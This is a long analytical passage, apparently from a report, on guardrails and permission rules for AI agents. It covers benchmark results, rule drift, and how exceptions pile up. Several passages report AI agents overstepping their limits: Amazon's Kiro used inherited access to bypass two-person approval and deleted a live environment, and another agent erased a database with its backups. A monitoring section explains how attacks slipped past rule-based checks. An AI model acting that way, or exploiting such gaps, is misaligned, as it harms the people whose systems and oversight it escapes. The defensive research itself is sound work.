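So far, nearly every gain in safety has reduced the number of completed tasks. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found the opposite. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy. A run succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. Four short checks read the database before the agent changed anything. One blocked the agent from cancelling a flight booking that was ineligible under the policy's conditions on fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken.

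Palumbo and colleagues also tested a monitor called FORGE on τ²-bench with three stronger models. FORGE applies formal rules and tracks which earlier messages and tool results could have influenced an action. The table shows both sets of results and FORGE's result on harmless AgentDojo runs.

| Checks | Test | Completion without checks | Completion with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddy and colleagues | τ²-bench, airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
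| Reddy and colleagues | τ²-bench, eight retail tasks | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | τ²-bench, airline | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | τ²-bench, retail | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | AgentDojo, no attacks | 83.7% | 62.5% |

The airline gain in the first row comes from a cheap model, GPT-4o mini. The researchers repeated the test with three times as many runs and found almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test. Palumbo and colleagues report 1,968 trials per model in their τ²-bench experiment, but running 164 tasks four times under each of the two conditions in their results gives 1,312. Their averages also hide some variation. In the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.5.

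A third τ²-bench experiment, reported in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), found no clear benefit from checks. It covered 2,160 conversations with and without them. Agents made a forbidden change in 11.1% of the conversations without checks, and adding checks did not significantly reduce this rate. In retail conversations with GPT-4.1, checks tended to do harm and were associated with 17 good outcomes turning bad and only 4 bad ones turning good, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

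Several differences between the experiments help to explain these results.

τ²-bench counts a forbidden cancellation as a failed task because it leaves the database in the wrong state. If a check blocks the cancellation, the agent gets another chance to succeed. Harmless AgentDojo runs almost never contain a violation, so a block can do little except hinder the agent.

A guardrail has less to do when the tools already enforce the policy. The airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even a forbidden one, while the retail tools refuse many forbidden requests themselves. Consistent with this, Im found that agents without checks made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. In the retail test by Reddy and colleagues, a bug in the checks also blocked corrected requests that the tools would have accepted.

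A check's accuracy depends partly on whether it has the facts that decide the case. Code can work out whether a customer may cancel a flight because the fare class and insurance are in the database, but no database records whether a user really wants to pay a new landlord. Im's checker was a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and it read only the first 800 characters of each message in the conversation. In one case, the order's status began at character 950, so it was cut off. The checker rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status. Im's result is therefore weak evidence about code-based rules, although a code-based rule with missing data would fail in much the same way.

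Zheng and colleagues tested how the message an agent receives after a correct block affects whether it tries the unsafe action again. Agents tried again 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the record had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy, but 1.6% of the time when they were told which condition had failed and given the current value. Reddy and colleagues also returned a reason with each refusal, and they note that some of their gain may come from the explanation rather than the block.

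Changing the rule within a single system can also change how many harmless tasks the agent completes. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies in FORGE on AgentDojo. One refused any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted text. The other checked whether the user had requested the effect and whether the target came from an acceptable source. Attacks succeeded at almost the same rate, 0.6% and 0.9%, but the agent completed 33.2% of harmless tasks under the first policy and 62.5% under the second.

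Reddy and colleagues found equally large differences between individual checks when they compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task.

| Check | Calls blocked | False blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 0 |
| Has the agent read the record before changing it? | 90 | 20 |
| Does the baggage change follow the allowance? | 42 | 40 |
| Is the passenger count staying the same? | 9 | 0 |

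The cancellation check produced almost all of the improvement. The baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42, but anyone who looked only at the overall rise in completion would have missed this.

### What the checks missed

Many of the misses in these experiments came from small gaps between a rule and the tools it covered. The three attacks that got past Yin's payee list all changed the user's password. The software treated a password change as high-risk, but the rule only compared recipients with the list, so it allowed password changes, which have no recipient. For email, the rule looked for a field called "recipient", while AgentDojo's email tool calls it "recipients", so the rule never checked any emails. It caused no false blocks and stopped no attacks, and the scores did not show the problem.

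Other misses arose because the rule relied on information that somebody else could alter. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line in the text available to their narrowed banking rule, which made the attacker's account look like a known payee. The rule then accepted 94% of the transfers it had previously flagged. They closed this gap by trusting an account number only if it came from a lookup the agent had actually made. Zheng and colleagues found a similar weakness in the guard that checks whether a record has changed. When the guard took the record's version number from the model, 4.9% of all decisions led to an unsafe change, compared with none when the software stored the number itself.

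Reddy and colleagues report that their checks cover only rules that code can decide from the database and the proposed call, so they can't enforce a policy that needs interpretation. If a check crashes, the software lets the action through, which avoids extra false blocks but may let a violation through. The agent can also fail a task after a correct block. In one task, it kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. GPT-5.2 did worse on three tasks with the checks than without them.

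Some of AgentDojo's attacks are meant only to get a certain sentence into the agent's final answer, and rules on tool calls do not govern that answer. None of Yin's travel rules reduced these attacks. They were also the only ones that still succeeded against FORGE once Palumbo and colleagues excluded attempts that the software had blocked.

Even the count of misses is uncertain. In an audit of the banking runs, Yin found 11 harmful transfers or redirected payments that AgentDojo's scoring had missed. Palumbo and colleagues found that AgentDojo also overcounts, because it records some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the harmful call. When they counted only attacks that took effect, FORGE's attack success rate fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. Grading by a language model would not remove this uncertainty. In a sample of Im's conversations, people confirmed 11 forbidden changes, but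 GPT-4.1 mini judged at least 10 of them acceptable.

### What the tests leave out

Attacks are far more common in these tests than in ordinary work. Palumbo and colleagues ran 949 attacked cases for every 97 harmless ones. If successful attacks were as rare as the shop's improper refunds (1 in 100), about 98% of the runs that the five general rules flagged would be harmless.

The attacks also worked less well on a newer model. The 45.7% success rate in Shavit's analysis comes from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. In 20 attacked runs with GPT-5.2 and no defense, none succeeded. With that model, a guardrail would have shown no security benefit in this test, while any false blocks would still have counted against it. More persistent attackers might do better, but Shavit did not test attacks designed to get around the checks.

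Most of these experiments also leave out the decision to ask a person. Testing this requires a user who can answer, and AgentDojo has none after the first message. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, comes closer. Kekatos and colleagues found that in 52.5% of its recorded conversations, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything. However, τ-bench contains no attacks, so it cannot show whether asking would have stopped one. None of the three sets of recordings on which Kekatos and colleagues tested their rules includes the time of each action, so they could not test a limit such as "three refunds a day".

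These experiments also leave out longer-term change. Reddy and colleagues wrote their checks from a fixed policy and tested them on a fixed set of tasks, and they say that running the unchanged checks on new tasks would be the cleaner test. In real use, the policy changes, the tools gain new fields, and some users switch a control off after it has blocked them too often. A real bank's customers add new payees for years, but AgentDojo's banking customer gets only one new landlord, and none of these experiments ran long enough to show how well a list of approved accounts would keep up.

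## What goes wrong when a rule is revised?

Rule drift is the growing gap between what the rules enforce and what the current policy, tools and work require. It can happen because the policy changes and nobody updates the code, because the tools or data change while the rule stays the same, or because somebody makes a mistake when revising the rule.

If the shop's management raises the refund limit from $200 to $300 and nobody edits the rule, supervisors keep receiving $250 refunds that no longer need their approval. If the payment service starts to take amounts in cents, the agent writes 500 for a $5 refund, and the unchanged rule sends it to a supervisor. If an engineer then changes the limit to 2,000 instead of 20,000, the limit becomes $20 instead of $200.

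Cloudflare, which filters web traffic for other companies' sites, raised its firewall's inspection limit to 1 megabyte per web request. This gave the firewall's rules more text to match, so they found more that looked like an attack. According to Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025), the change caused a surge in false positives, and the company reversed it for paying customers.

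### Keeping up with a changing policy

Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026), in *Context2Agent Bench*, tested how well AI systems keep a customer-support agent up to date. A coding agent, the builder, reads a simulated company's documents and chats and builds a support agent from them. The company then changes its policies five times. Each time, the builder has to update the support agent without a list of what changed. The changes are of four kinds:

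- **A value or an owner changes.** For example, the security team takes over responsibility for leaked access keys.
- **A new scenario appears**, such as children who fly alone.
- **The company withdraws a clause**, such as a bonus on travel credit.
- **The company renames a label** that staff put on tickets.

Each kind of revision would affect a code-based guardrail differently. If a value changes, the old rule still runs but gives the wrong answer. A new scenario may match no rule, so the default applies. A withdrawn clause leaves behind a rule that should have been removed. Renaming a label can disable a rule without an error message. For example, if the shop renames its "gold" customers "premium", an exception for gold customers stops matching.

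The largest test used a simulated airline with more than 10,000 documents. Six builders each built a support agent in six different designs. In four designs, the builder rewrote the policies as notes, prompts or a graph of linked facts. In the other two, the agent searched the original documents. The table shows the share of tickets the agents resolved correctly.

| Design | New rules | Unchanged rules | Changed rules |
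| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph of linked facts | 59% | 53% | 55% |
| Rewritten notes, read with file commands | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| Rewritten policies in prompts | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Rewritten notes, search index | 49% | 45% | 46% |
| Original documents, read with file commands | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Original documents, search index | 47% | 41% | 34% |

When Devanathan and colleagues compared changed rules with new ones, the two designs that kept the original documents lost 11 and 13 points, and the others lost 3 to 7. Superseded pages stay in the original documents, where the agent can still find them. Unchanged rules are arguably a better baseline, since the agent has also had them for some time. Against that baseline, those two designs lost 7 points each, while the graph and the indexed notes lost nothing. However, each group of rules was tested on different tickets, and the researchers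 ran each combination only once, so small gaps mean little.

These support agents worked mostly from rules written in prose, and they did not always apply the current rule even when they had it. When ineligible customers politely asked for an exception, about nine in ten agents paid money the airline did not owe, even with the rule in their notes. Most of the few that refused worked through a checklist of conditions before deciding whether to pay.

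Some updates also broke agents that had been working. In a smaller simulated company, one update capped the size of each prompt. Two builders, Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3, tested their revised agents without the cap, and the agents failed after the update because their prompts were too long. Sonnet 5.5 tested with the cap, and its agent resolved nearly every ticket at that stage. But at an earlier update, Sonnet 5.5 had chosen which documents to read by their modification dates and missed the newly added ones.

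### Conflict and regression

Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, give exact definitions of two ways in which a revision can fail. In their notation, a rule r has a decision d_r, either allow or refuse, and Scope(r) is the set of all events that meet its condition. Two rules r and r′ conflict if

```
d_r ≠ d_r′   and   Scope(r) ∩ Scope(r′) ≠ ∅
```

In words, they give opposite decisions and at least one possible event matches both. For regression, let e be a past event, y the correct decision on it, and G the decision that a whole set of rules gives. The revised rules regress on e if

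```
G_old(e) = y   but   G_new(e) ≠ y
```

A regression occurs when the new rules get an event wrong that the old rules got right. Deleting a rule can also cause a regression, because the event may then match no rule and get no decision.

Suppose now that the shop refuses refunds above $200 outright, and also refuses every refund to an account flagged for fraud. A manufacturer recalls a kettle, and the shop adds a rule for recalled products:

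```
limit:   refuse if amount > 200
fraud:   refuse if account is flagged
recall:  allow  if product is recalled and amount <= 500
```

The limit and the recall rule conflict on a $300 refund for a recalled product. If refusals always override approvals, as they do in AgentCore, the new rule has no effect between $200 and $500, the range the shop wrote it for. If the recall rule overrides every other rule, the $300 refund goes out, but so does the same refund to a flagged account, which is a regression because the old rules correctly refused it.

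In a product that lets a team rank its rules, the shop can put the fraud rule first, the recall rule second and the limit last, and all these cases are decided correctly. If refusal always overrides approval, the shop has to rewrite the limit. The obvious rewrite is "refuse if amount > 200 and the product is not recalled". If the shop also restricts the recall rule to accounts that aren't flagged, no two rules conflict any more. But a $600 refund on a recalled product now matches no rule, so it goes through if the default is allow. The shop can fix this regression by adding a rule that refuses anything above $500.

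Replaying old cases through the new rules would reveal this mistake if the records include a refund of more than $500 on a recalled product. Somebody also has to update the correct answers. If the shop refused a $300 refund on the kettle last month, the refusal was right at the time, but the new policy allows the refund. A replay that still has "refuse" as the correct answer would report this intended change as a regression. To deal with this, Devanathan and colleagues worked out the correct result for every carried-over ticket again after each policy change.

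### Learning rules from feedback

Nguyen and colleagues built VEPA, a system that starts with no rules and writes its own. After each batch of events, it receives the correct decision for some of the events and revises its rules in four steps.

1. A language model proposes edits. It can add, delete or rewrite a rule, split a broad rule into narrower ones, or merge rules that say the same thing. VEPA considers up to 30 proposals per update.
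2. Ordinary code rejects any proposal that contains an invalid rule or a conflict. Every field has a fixed list of possible values, so the code can check all possible events and not just recorded ones. It returns an example of the conflict to the model.
3. The code replays earlier cases and scores each proposal on the mistakes it repairs and the correct decisions it preserves. VEPA picks the proposal whose lower score is highest.
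4. A new rule stays inactive until enough past cases support it.

The last step works by estimating q, the share of matching events that the rule decides wrongly. Before any evidence, VEPA treats every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s cases that support the rule and c that contradict it, the estimate is

```
q ~ Beta(1 + c, 1 + s)
```

and the rule becomes active once the median of this distribution is 5% or less. That takes 13 supporting cases if none contradict the rule, about 32 if one does and about 51 if two do.

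This is a fairly low bar. After s supporting cases and no contradictions, the probability that the true error rate exceeds 5% is 0.95^(s+1), which is 49% after 13 cases. Reducing that probability to 5% would take 58 cases. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that rules could become active with little feedback. They note that the supporting cases may include the ones that led the model to propose the rule, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

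They tested VEPA on a stream of recorded agent behavior from three benchmarks, against two systems that keep their policies in prose and two older methods for learning rules. In the table, F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both false blocks and misses. The regression rate is the share of cases that a method later got wrong, out of those that all five methods initially decided correctly.

| Method | F1 at the end | Regression rate |
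| --- | --- | --- |
| VEPA | 0.86 | 3.8% |
| LiSA (prose policies) | 0.80 | 8.5% |
| RIPPER (learned rules, rebuilt after every batch) | 0.79 | 12.7% |
| AGrail (prose checklist) | 0.78 | 7.5% |
| Hoeffding Tree (learned rules, updated gradually) | 0.76 | 6.6% |

RIPPER scored about as well as LiSA but broke the most previously correct decisions, which is a reason to edit existing rules rather than rewrite them from scratch. VEPA also broke some correct decisions because it prohibits only conflicts. It weighs these regressions against repairs, so it may allow a few regressions to get more repairs.

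The F1 scores cover only events that VEPA's active rules decided. When the researchers ran the benchmarks separately, those rules decided 80% to 89% of events by the final round. VEPA also did best on all events when a language model decided the rest. In another test that counted undecided events as errors, removing the check in step 2 lowered F1 by 0.13, compared with only 0.03 for removing the evidence requirement.

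The correct answers in these benchmarks never changed partway through, so the tests measure how well VEPA learns a fixed policy. A real policy change would be harder. By the formula above, a rule with 500 supporting cases would stay active until about 26 cases contradicted it. An edit could remove it sooner, but the replay would count the 500 old cases against that edit. When the shop announces a recall, it already knows the policy has changed and has no reason to wait for evidence.

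VEPA's weak point is the step before the rules are applied, when a language model reads each raw event and fills in typed fields, such as the recipient, the sensitivity of the data and whether anyone authorized the action. If the model records a customer's false claim as an authorization, VEPA will apply the rules correctly to false information. Nguyen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantees to what happens after this step.

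A rule can also go wrong when a fact is missing. The model enters "unknown" when it can't determine a field, and the rules treat that as an ordinary value. A condition such as "account status is not in {flagged}" is therefore true of an account whose status is unknown, unless the rule also lists "unknown". The fields and their possible values are also fixed, so without a field for recalls, no edit can express the shop's new rule. Even a new dollar limit could require a change to the fields, because VEPA's conditions compare categories, not numbers.

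### Translating a written policy into rules

Most companies start from a written policy, and a language model can turn it into code. To measure how often this goes wrong, Yu and colleagues, whose guardrail NOMOS ignores the agent's own claims, had a 26-billion-parameter model extract rules from the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench. Simple checks on the proposed rules and the list of tools found structural defects in 29 of 79 airline rules (37%) and 7 of 53 retail rules (13%).

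The retail policy says to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past it. In the airline rules, a requirement for the customer's confirmation also covered eight tools that only look things up or calculate. Other candidate rules read a field that the tool doesn't have. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, and 6 of its 91 candidate rules read a missing field.

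To see what the checks prevented, Yu and colleagues turned them off for a separate set of candidate rules. Of the resulting rules, 8 of the 14 for airlines and 3 of the 5 for retail could not function. With the checks on, every rule could function. But the checks examine each rule separately. Two rules can each block the tool that would satisfy the other, and a file containing such a pair loaded without warning.

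A rule can also run without error and still misstate the policy. A telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The model produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are legitimate. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without a guardrail had succeeded. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in them. The same condition also applied to a tool that restores a phone line, where it blocked none of the 44 uses. The right repair was to remove the condition from the payment tool only.

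Their replay reports a rule only if it refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful conversations, so it didn't report an airline rule that refused 5 of 6 bookings. A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a rule is wrong, because the unguarded agent often made two changes after a single confirmation from the customer, which the guardrail doesn't permit.

A repair can also make a rule too broad. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, one rule never took effect because it looked for a field that the tool lacked. An automatic repair replaced its condition with a broader one. After the repair, the harmful call ran in none of the 105 attacks, down from 15, but the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

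### Adding a rule while agents are running

Some changes can't wait for a new release of the agent. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that keeps its rules in a shared store outside the agents, so an administrator can add one while the agents are running. One of its rules stops an agent from copying a phone number from the user's contacts into a calendar entry. The software records the numbers it encounters in the contacts and checks later actions for them.

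The guardrail decided 27 of 30 test cases correctly. In 6 basic cases, it allowed the action before the new rule arrived and refused it afterwards. Another 12 cases differed from the rule in some respect, such as the source of the data, and the guardrail rightly allowed 11 of them. The last 12 tested edge cases in the matching, and the guardrail decided 10 correctly.

Chen and colleagues trace all three failures to faulty matching. A short string of digits, or the last part of a number, could count as a match for a stored phone number, so a meeting in room 8888 could look like a leak of a number ending in 8888. The third failure was a case-sensitive email comparison. They propose requiring a minimum number of digits for a match and ignoring case when comparing emails.

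The new rules covered only actions that no earlier rule had restricted, so the test shows that a new rule takes effect immediately, but not what happens when it contradicts an old one.

### A firewall rule that passed its tests

A rule can make the right decisions and still bring down the system that runs it. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) is the company's own account of such a case. At 13:42 UTC, Cloudflare released a small change to the firewall rules that detect a common attack on websites. Processor use across its worldwide network rose to nearly 100%, and visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages. The outage lasted 27 minutes.

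The new rule contained a regular expression, a pattern that describes text. Part of it amounted to `.*.*=.*`, which means "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". The software tries one way of dividing the text between the first two "anythings", and if that fails, it goes back and tries another. Matching "x=x" takes 23 steps, but matching "x=" followed by 20 x's takes 555.

Cloudflare had tested the rule by sending the firewall many requests, some that it should block and some that it should let through, but the tests did not measure processor use. A few weeks earlier, engineers had mistakenly removed a safeguard against excessive processor use while trying to make the firewall use less processing power. The builders in Context2Agent Bench who left out the prompt cap had a similar gap in their tests, which also lacked the condition that later caused the failure.

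Cloudflare released the rule in "simulate" mode, which records what a rule would have done without blocking anything, but the software still has to run the rule's pattern. Cloudflare normally released new software to its own staff first, then to a few customers, and then to everyone. Firewall rules skipped these stages so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks. This rule was not urgent, but it reached the whole network in seconds.

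Removing it took much longer. Engineers couldn't log in to their internal control panel, because the login service ran on the network that had failed. They had to use a bypass that few of them had practiced, and at 14:07 they switched off the entire firewall.

Afterwards, Cloudflare restored the safeguard, inspected all 3,868 of its managed rules for similar patterns and planned to add performance measurements to the tests. It also decided to release rules in stages, except when responding to an active attack. Graham-Cumming lists 11 causes and warns against settling on a single one.

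Switching a rule off is also a revision, and it led to another outage on December 5, 2025. Cloudflare (2025) says that the outage lasted about 25 minutes and that the affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it served. Cyber Daily reports that engineers had disabled an internal testing tool for the firewall, and that this change went out worldwide without a gradual rollout. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), engineers had used the emergency switch for rules many times, but never on a rule whose action was "execute", and the software failed when it tried to process the result.

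### Comparing two versions of a policy

A replay covers only what has already happened. Suppose one refund request in 10,000 comes from a flagged account and concerns a recalled product. At 1,000 requests a day, a week of records has about a 50% chance of containing no such request (0.9999^7000), in which case a replay would miss the shop's regression.

Yu and colleagues mention two tools that compare the rules themselves. The analyzer for Cedar, the language behind AgentCore's rules, looks for conflicting policies and for vacuous ones, such as a rule whose condition no request can meet. The third version of Progent, a system that restricts which tools an agent may use, classifies each update by whether it narrows or expands what the agent may do. It does this with a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist.

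For the shop, the solver would look for members of two sets:

```
newly allowed = { e : G_old(e) = refuse and G_new(e) = allow }
newly refused = { e : G_old(e) = allow  and G_new(e) = refuse }
```

The first set contains cases that the old rules stopped and the revision allows, and the second contains cases that the old rules allowed and the revision blocks. If either set is empty, the revision makes no changes of that kind. When the recall rule overrides every other rule, the first set includes a $300 refund on a recalled product to a flagged account. A solver can find this case even if no such customer has ever written in.

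The comparison doesn't show whether the shop should pay that customer. The shop might want to, if the kettle is dangerous and the customer really did buy it. The proof also covers only the field values as the rules interpret them, so the result is the same even if the fraud flag is wrong or the payment service has switched to cents.

Comparing the rules with a second, independently written set can also miss errors. The airline policy in τ²-bench says that passengers cannot modify basic economy flights, but it does let them change cabin. NOMOS turned the first part into a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights, which is also the tool for changing cabins. On recorded conversations, the compiled airline rules refused 228 calls, and a hand-written set containing the same mistake refused all 228 too. Yu and colleagues discovered the error only when they gave another language model the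 full policy and the conversations, then checked the refusals it flagged as wrong. Three of these had blocked cabin changes that the policy allows. The model did not flag a fourth refusal with the same error because it had misread the policy in the same way.

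## How do exceptions pile up, and what do they do to the rules?

Most exceptions start with a complaint. Suppose a small hotel buys its kettles from the shop, and a $260 refund to the hotel waits two days for a supervisor. The hotel's manager phones, and someone at the shop adds a rule that pays the hotel's refunds at once. A delay or a false block hurts a specific customer right away, and an exception fixes the problem in a minute. Three years later, the hotel has new owners whom nobody at the shop has met, but the rule still pays the hotel's refunds at once, and nobody has a reason to review it.

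Deleting the exception would take more work than adding it did. Somebody would have to find out why it was added and whether anyone still depends on it, and a wrong guess would bring another angry call. Leaving it in place does no visible harm until an improper refund goes out, and even then the shop may not notice. An obsolete restriction is easier to notice because it keeps blocking proper refunds and people complain. Complaints therefore tend to loosen the rules over the years.

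Exceptions that look small can add up. If a rule sends all refunds above $200 to a supervisor, and five exceptions each exempt a fifth of those refunds and overlap only by chance, the supervisor sees about 33% of them (0.8^5). The rule's text hasn't changed, so a manager who reads only that rule will think the supervisor sees them all.

The order of precedence affects how visible exceptions are. In OpenCode, an exception can be listed below the strict rule it weakens, so readers can see both. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code's deny rules cannot have exceptions, so a user has to narrow or delete the rule, and the settings then contain no record that the case was an exception.

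### From one approval to a standing permission

A user can create an exception without writing a rule, just by answering a permission prompt. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. Some of the proposals let users choose "Always", "Once" or "Never", as phones do. Two of them, IsolateGPT and GAAP, treat a user's answer as a change of policy and apply it to later requests.

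An "always" approval needs a rule for which later requests count as the same. Suppose the supervisor approves the $300 refund for the coffee machine and ticks "don't ask again". The software could store an exception for that order, that customer, all coffee machines, all refunds up to $300, or the refund tool as a whole. The supervisor was thinking about one broken machine, and nearly all of these exceptions cover far more.

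*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how OpenCode sets the breadth of an exception. The approval prompt is for the exact command, but if the user picks "always allow", OpenCode keeps only the first few words and allows anything after them. The number of words comes from a dictionary of about 130 entries, which a language model wrote. For git, a tool that records changes to a program, the number is two, so choosing "always allow" for one commit creates the exception `git commit *`. This is much narrower than allowing all of git, but it also covers `git commit --no-verify`, which skips the checks that a project runs before accepting a change.

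These exceptions can be hard for others to find. Claude Code saves approvals in a local settings file that programmers don't share with the rest of the project, so a colleague reviewing the team's rules won't see them. Michael and Roesner also note that users often grant too many permissions when prompts overwhelm them. The commercial agents let people change their permissions later, but most of the research proposals don't include this option.

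### What Claude Code users had allowed by June 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule in their settings that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which Anthropic treats as practically equivalent to allowing any command. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every 5 weeks.

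If the 49.5%, 5% and 43% are all shares of active users, about 97% of the people who wrote a rule allowed almost everything. The wording could also mean that the 5% and 43% are shares of the people who wrote a rule, which would be about 24% of all users. Even then, about half of the people who wrote a rule made an exception that removes most of the protection.

62% of users had switched prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The 62% includes anyone who did this even once, so it doesn't measure how many people work that way every day. The figures also don't measure how many exceptions had outlived their purpose. Anthropic published them to argue for replacing prompts with a model-based reviewer, so it had a reason to choose striking numbers, but they come from real settings rather than a survey. The reviewer sets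 aside broad rules, but these stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches modes.

### When a permission outlasts its purpose

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. In 44 of the incidents, a permission given for one purpose carried over to another. For example, Microsoft's Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private.

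In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug with elevated access inherited from an engineer, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve a change to a live system. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment, and an AWS service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. The engineer's access hadn't expired and may have been reasonable for the engineer, but it should not have passed to the agent along with the task.

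In another incident from the same collection, a coding agent took about nine seconds to erase a company's database and all the backups stored with it. The agent used an access token, a kind of digital key, that was issued for managing web domains but could also delete production data.

These counts cover only reported failures, so they don't measure how often such failures happen. They also combine permissions that had gone stale with permissions that were too broad from the start. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) separates the two in 17 security advisories (published notices of flaws) from three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, even though nothing had changed since the approval was given. In the other 5, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it changed. The sample is small and includes only flaws the vendors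 had already fixed, but it suggests that removing old permissions would leave much of the problem in place.

Researchers have done little work on how to withdraw permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 72 dealt with authority. Those 72 offered ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to revoke them, let them expire or tell whether an action relied on a permission that was still current.

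### Suppressed warnings that hide nothing

Programmers have left a long record of similar exceptions in their use of static analyzers, which are programs that read other programs and warn about likely mistakes. If a warning seems wrong or unimportant, a programmer can add a comment that suppresses it, but the comment also suppresses later warnings of the same kind in the same place.

*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked suppressions through the history of ten Python projects. The number of suppressions generally rose over time. When it fell sharply, developers had usually deleted a lot of code or fixed the underlying problems, and one project had switched to another analyzer. If developers removed a suppression, they tended to do so early, and some of the rest stayed for more than eight years.

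In the latest versions of the ten projects, 952 of 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) no longer hid any warning. The researchers also looked for suppressions that, as the code changed, had started to hide additional warnings the programmer had probably never seen.

| What the suppression covers | Suppressions in the latest versions | Hide nothing | Began to hide additional warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
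| A whole file | 104 | 38 (37%) | 34 |
| A class or function | 68 | 32 (47%) | 3 |
| A block of code | 674 | 409 (61%) | 18 |
| A single line | 1,027 | 473 (46%) | 4 |
| Total | 1,873 | 952 (51%) | 59 |

The last column comes from 1,537 suppression histories, a somewhat different set from the other columns, so exact rates would be misleading. Whole-file suppressions were still heavily overrepresented, making up about 6% of the total but 34 of the 59 suppressions that hid later warnings. Single-line suppressions became useless at a similar or higher rate but rarely hid anything new. The 59 suppressions hid at least 184 later warnings. Six of them had hidden nothing for a while before they started hiding warnings again, so an exception that has become useless can still do harm later.

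Most useless suppressions match nothing, so software can find them. The hotel's exception still matches real refunds, and software can't detect that the hotel has new owners. The 50.8% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of guardrail exceptions that are obsolete, which could be higher or lower.

The suppression studies also suggest that not every exception begins with a false block. Hu and colleagues list false positives among the common reasons for suppressing a warning, but Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, found that they accounted for only a minor share of suppressions. Many suppressions left a real weakness in the code for someone to deal with later. Some of the shop's exceptions could likewise come from supervisors who were tired of approving refunds that did need a second look.

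### Large firewall rule sets

Firewall rules are more like guardrail rules because they allow or refuse traffic. In *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, Wool (2009) checked 84 corporate rule sets from 2003 to 2005 for 36 kinds of error. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule that let some source reach any destination using any service, the network equivalent of allowing every shell command.

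Wool measured complexity, written FC, for firewalls from two manufacturers. For Check Point firewalls it is the number of rules times the number of network connections, plus the number of defined machines and groups. For Cisco firewalls it is the length of the configuration file minus 50 lines. Across both, the number of error types in a rule set was roughly

```
errors = 8 × log10(FC) − 10
```

A rule set with a complexity of 100 would have about 6 kinds of error, and one with a complexity of 1,000 about 14. Wool concludes that small rule sets are safer and suggests giving a new part of the network its own small firewall instead of adding rules to the main one.

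Part of this relationship probably exists because a longer list has more chances to contain at least one error of each kind. The companies had also bought software to audit their firewalls, some apparently because the rules had become too complex to manage, so the sample may lean toward bad cases. Wool examined each rule set only once, so the study can show that the complex ones were in worse condition, but not that exceptions accumulated in any of them.

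*Provably Secure Networks* (2017) analyzed a university department's firewall that had about 2,983 rules in November 2013, compared with an average of 144 in the 37 corporate rule sets in Wool's earlier study. The firewall generally blocked outside access to internal machines, but there were many exceptions.

### Why files of prose rules keep growing

The best data on how rule sets grow over time concern rules written in prose, not code. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 software repositories and found that the number of instructions in a file grew by 226% on average over the file's lifetime.

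Developers seldom removed instructions one at a time. About 67% of deleted instructions were removed in a rewrite that cut at least three-quarters of the file. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through their first rewrite, the median file shrank by 73% and then grew by 4.8% per revision, compared with 2.8% before the rewrite.

Chakrabarti explains the growth by forgetting. A developer can safely delete an instruction only if it is superfluous and the reason for adding it is still known. The chance of deletion at age a, counted in revisions, is then roughly

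```
h(a) = e^(−ba) × s(a)
```

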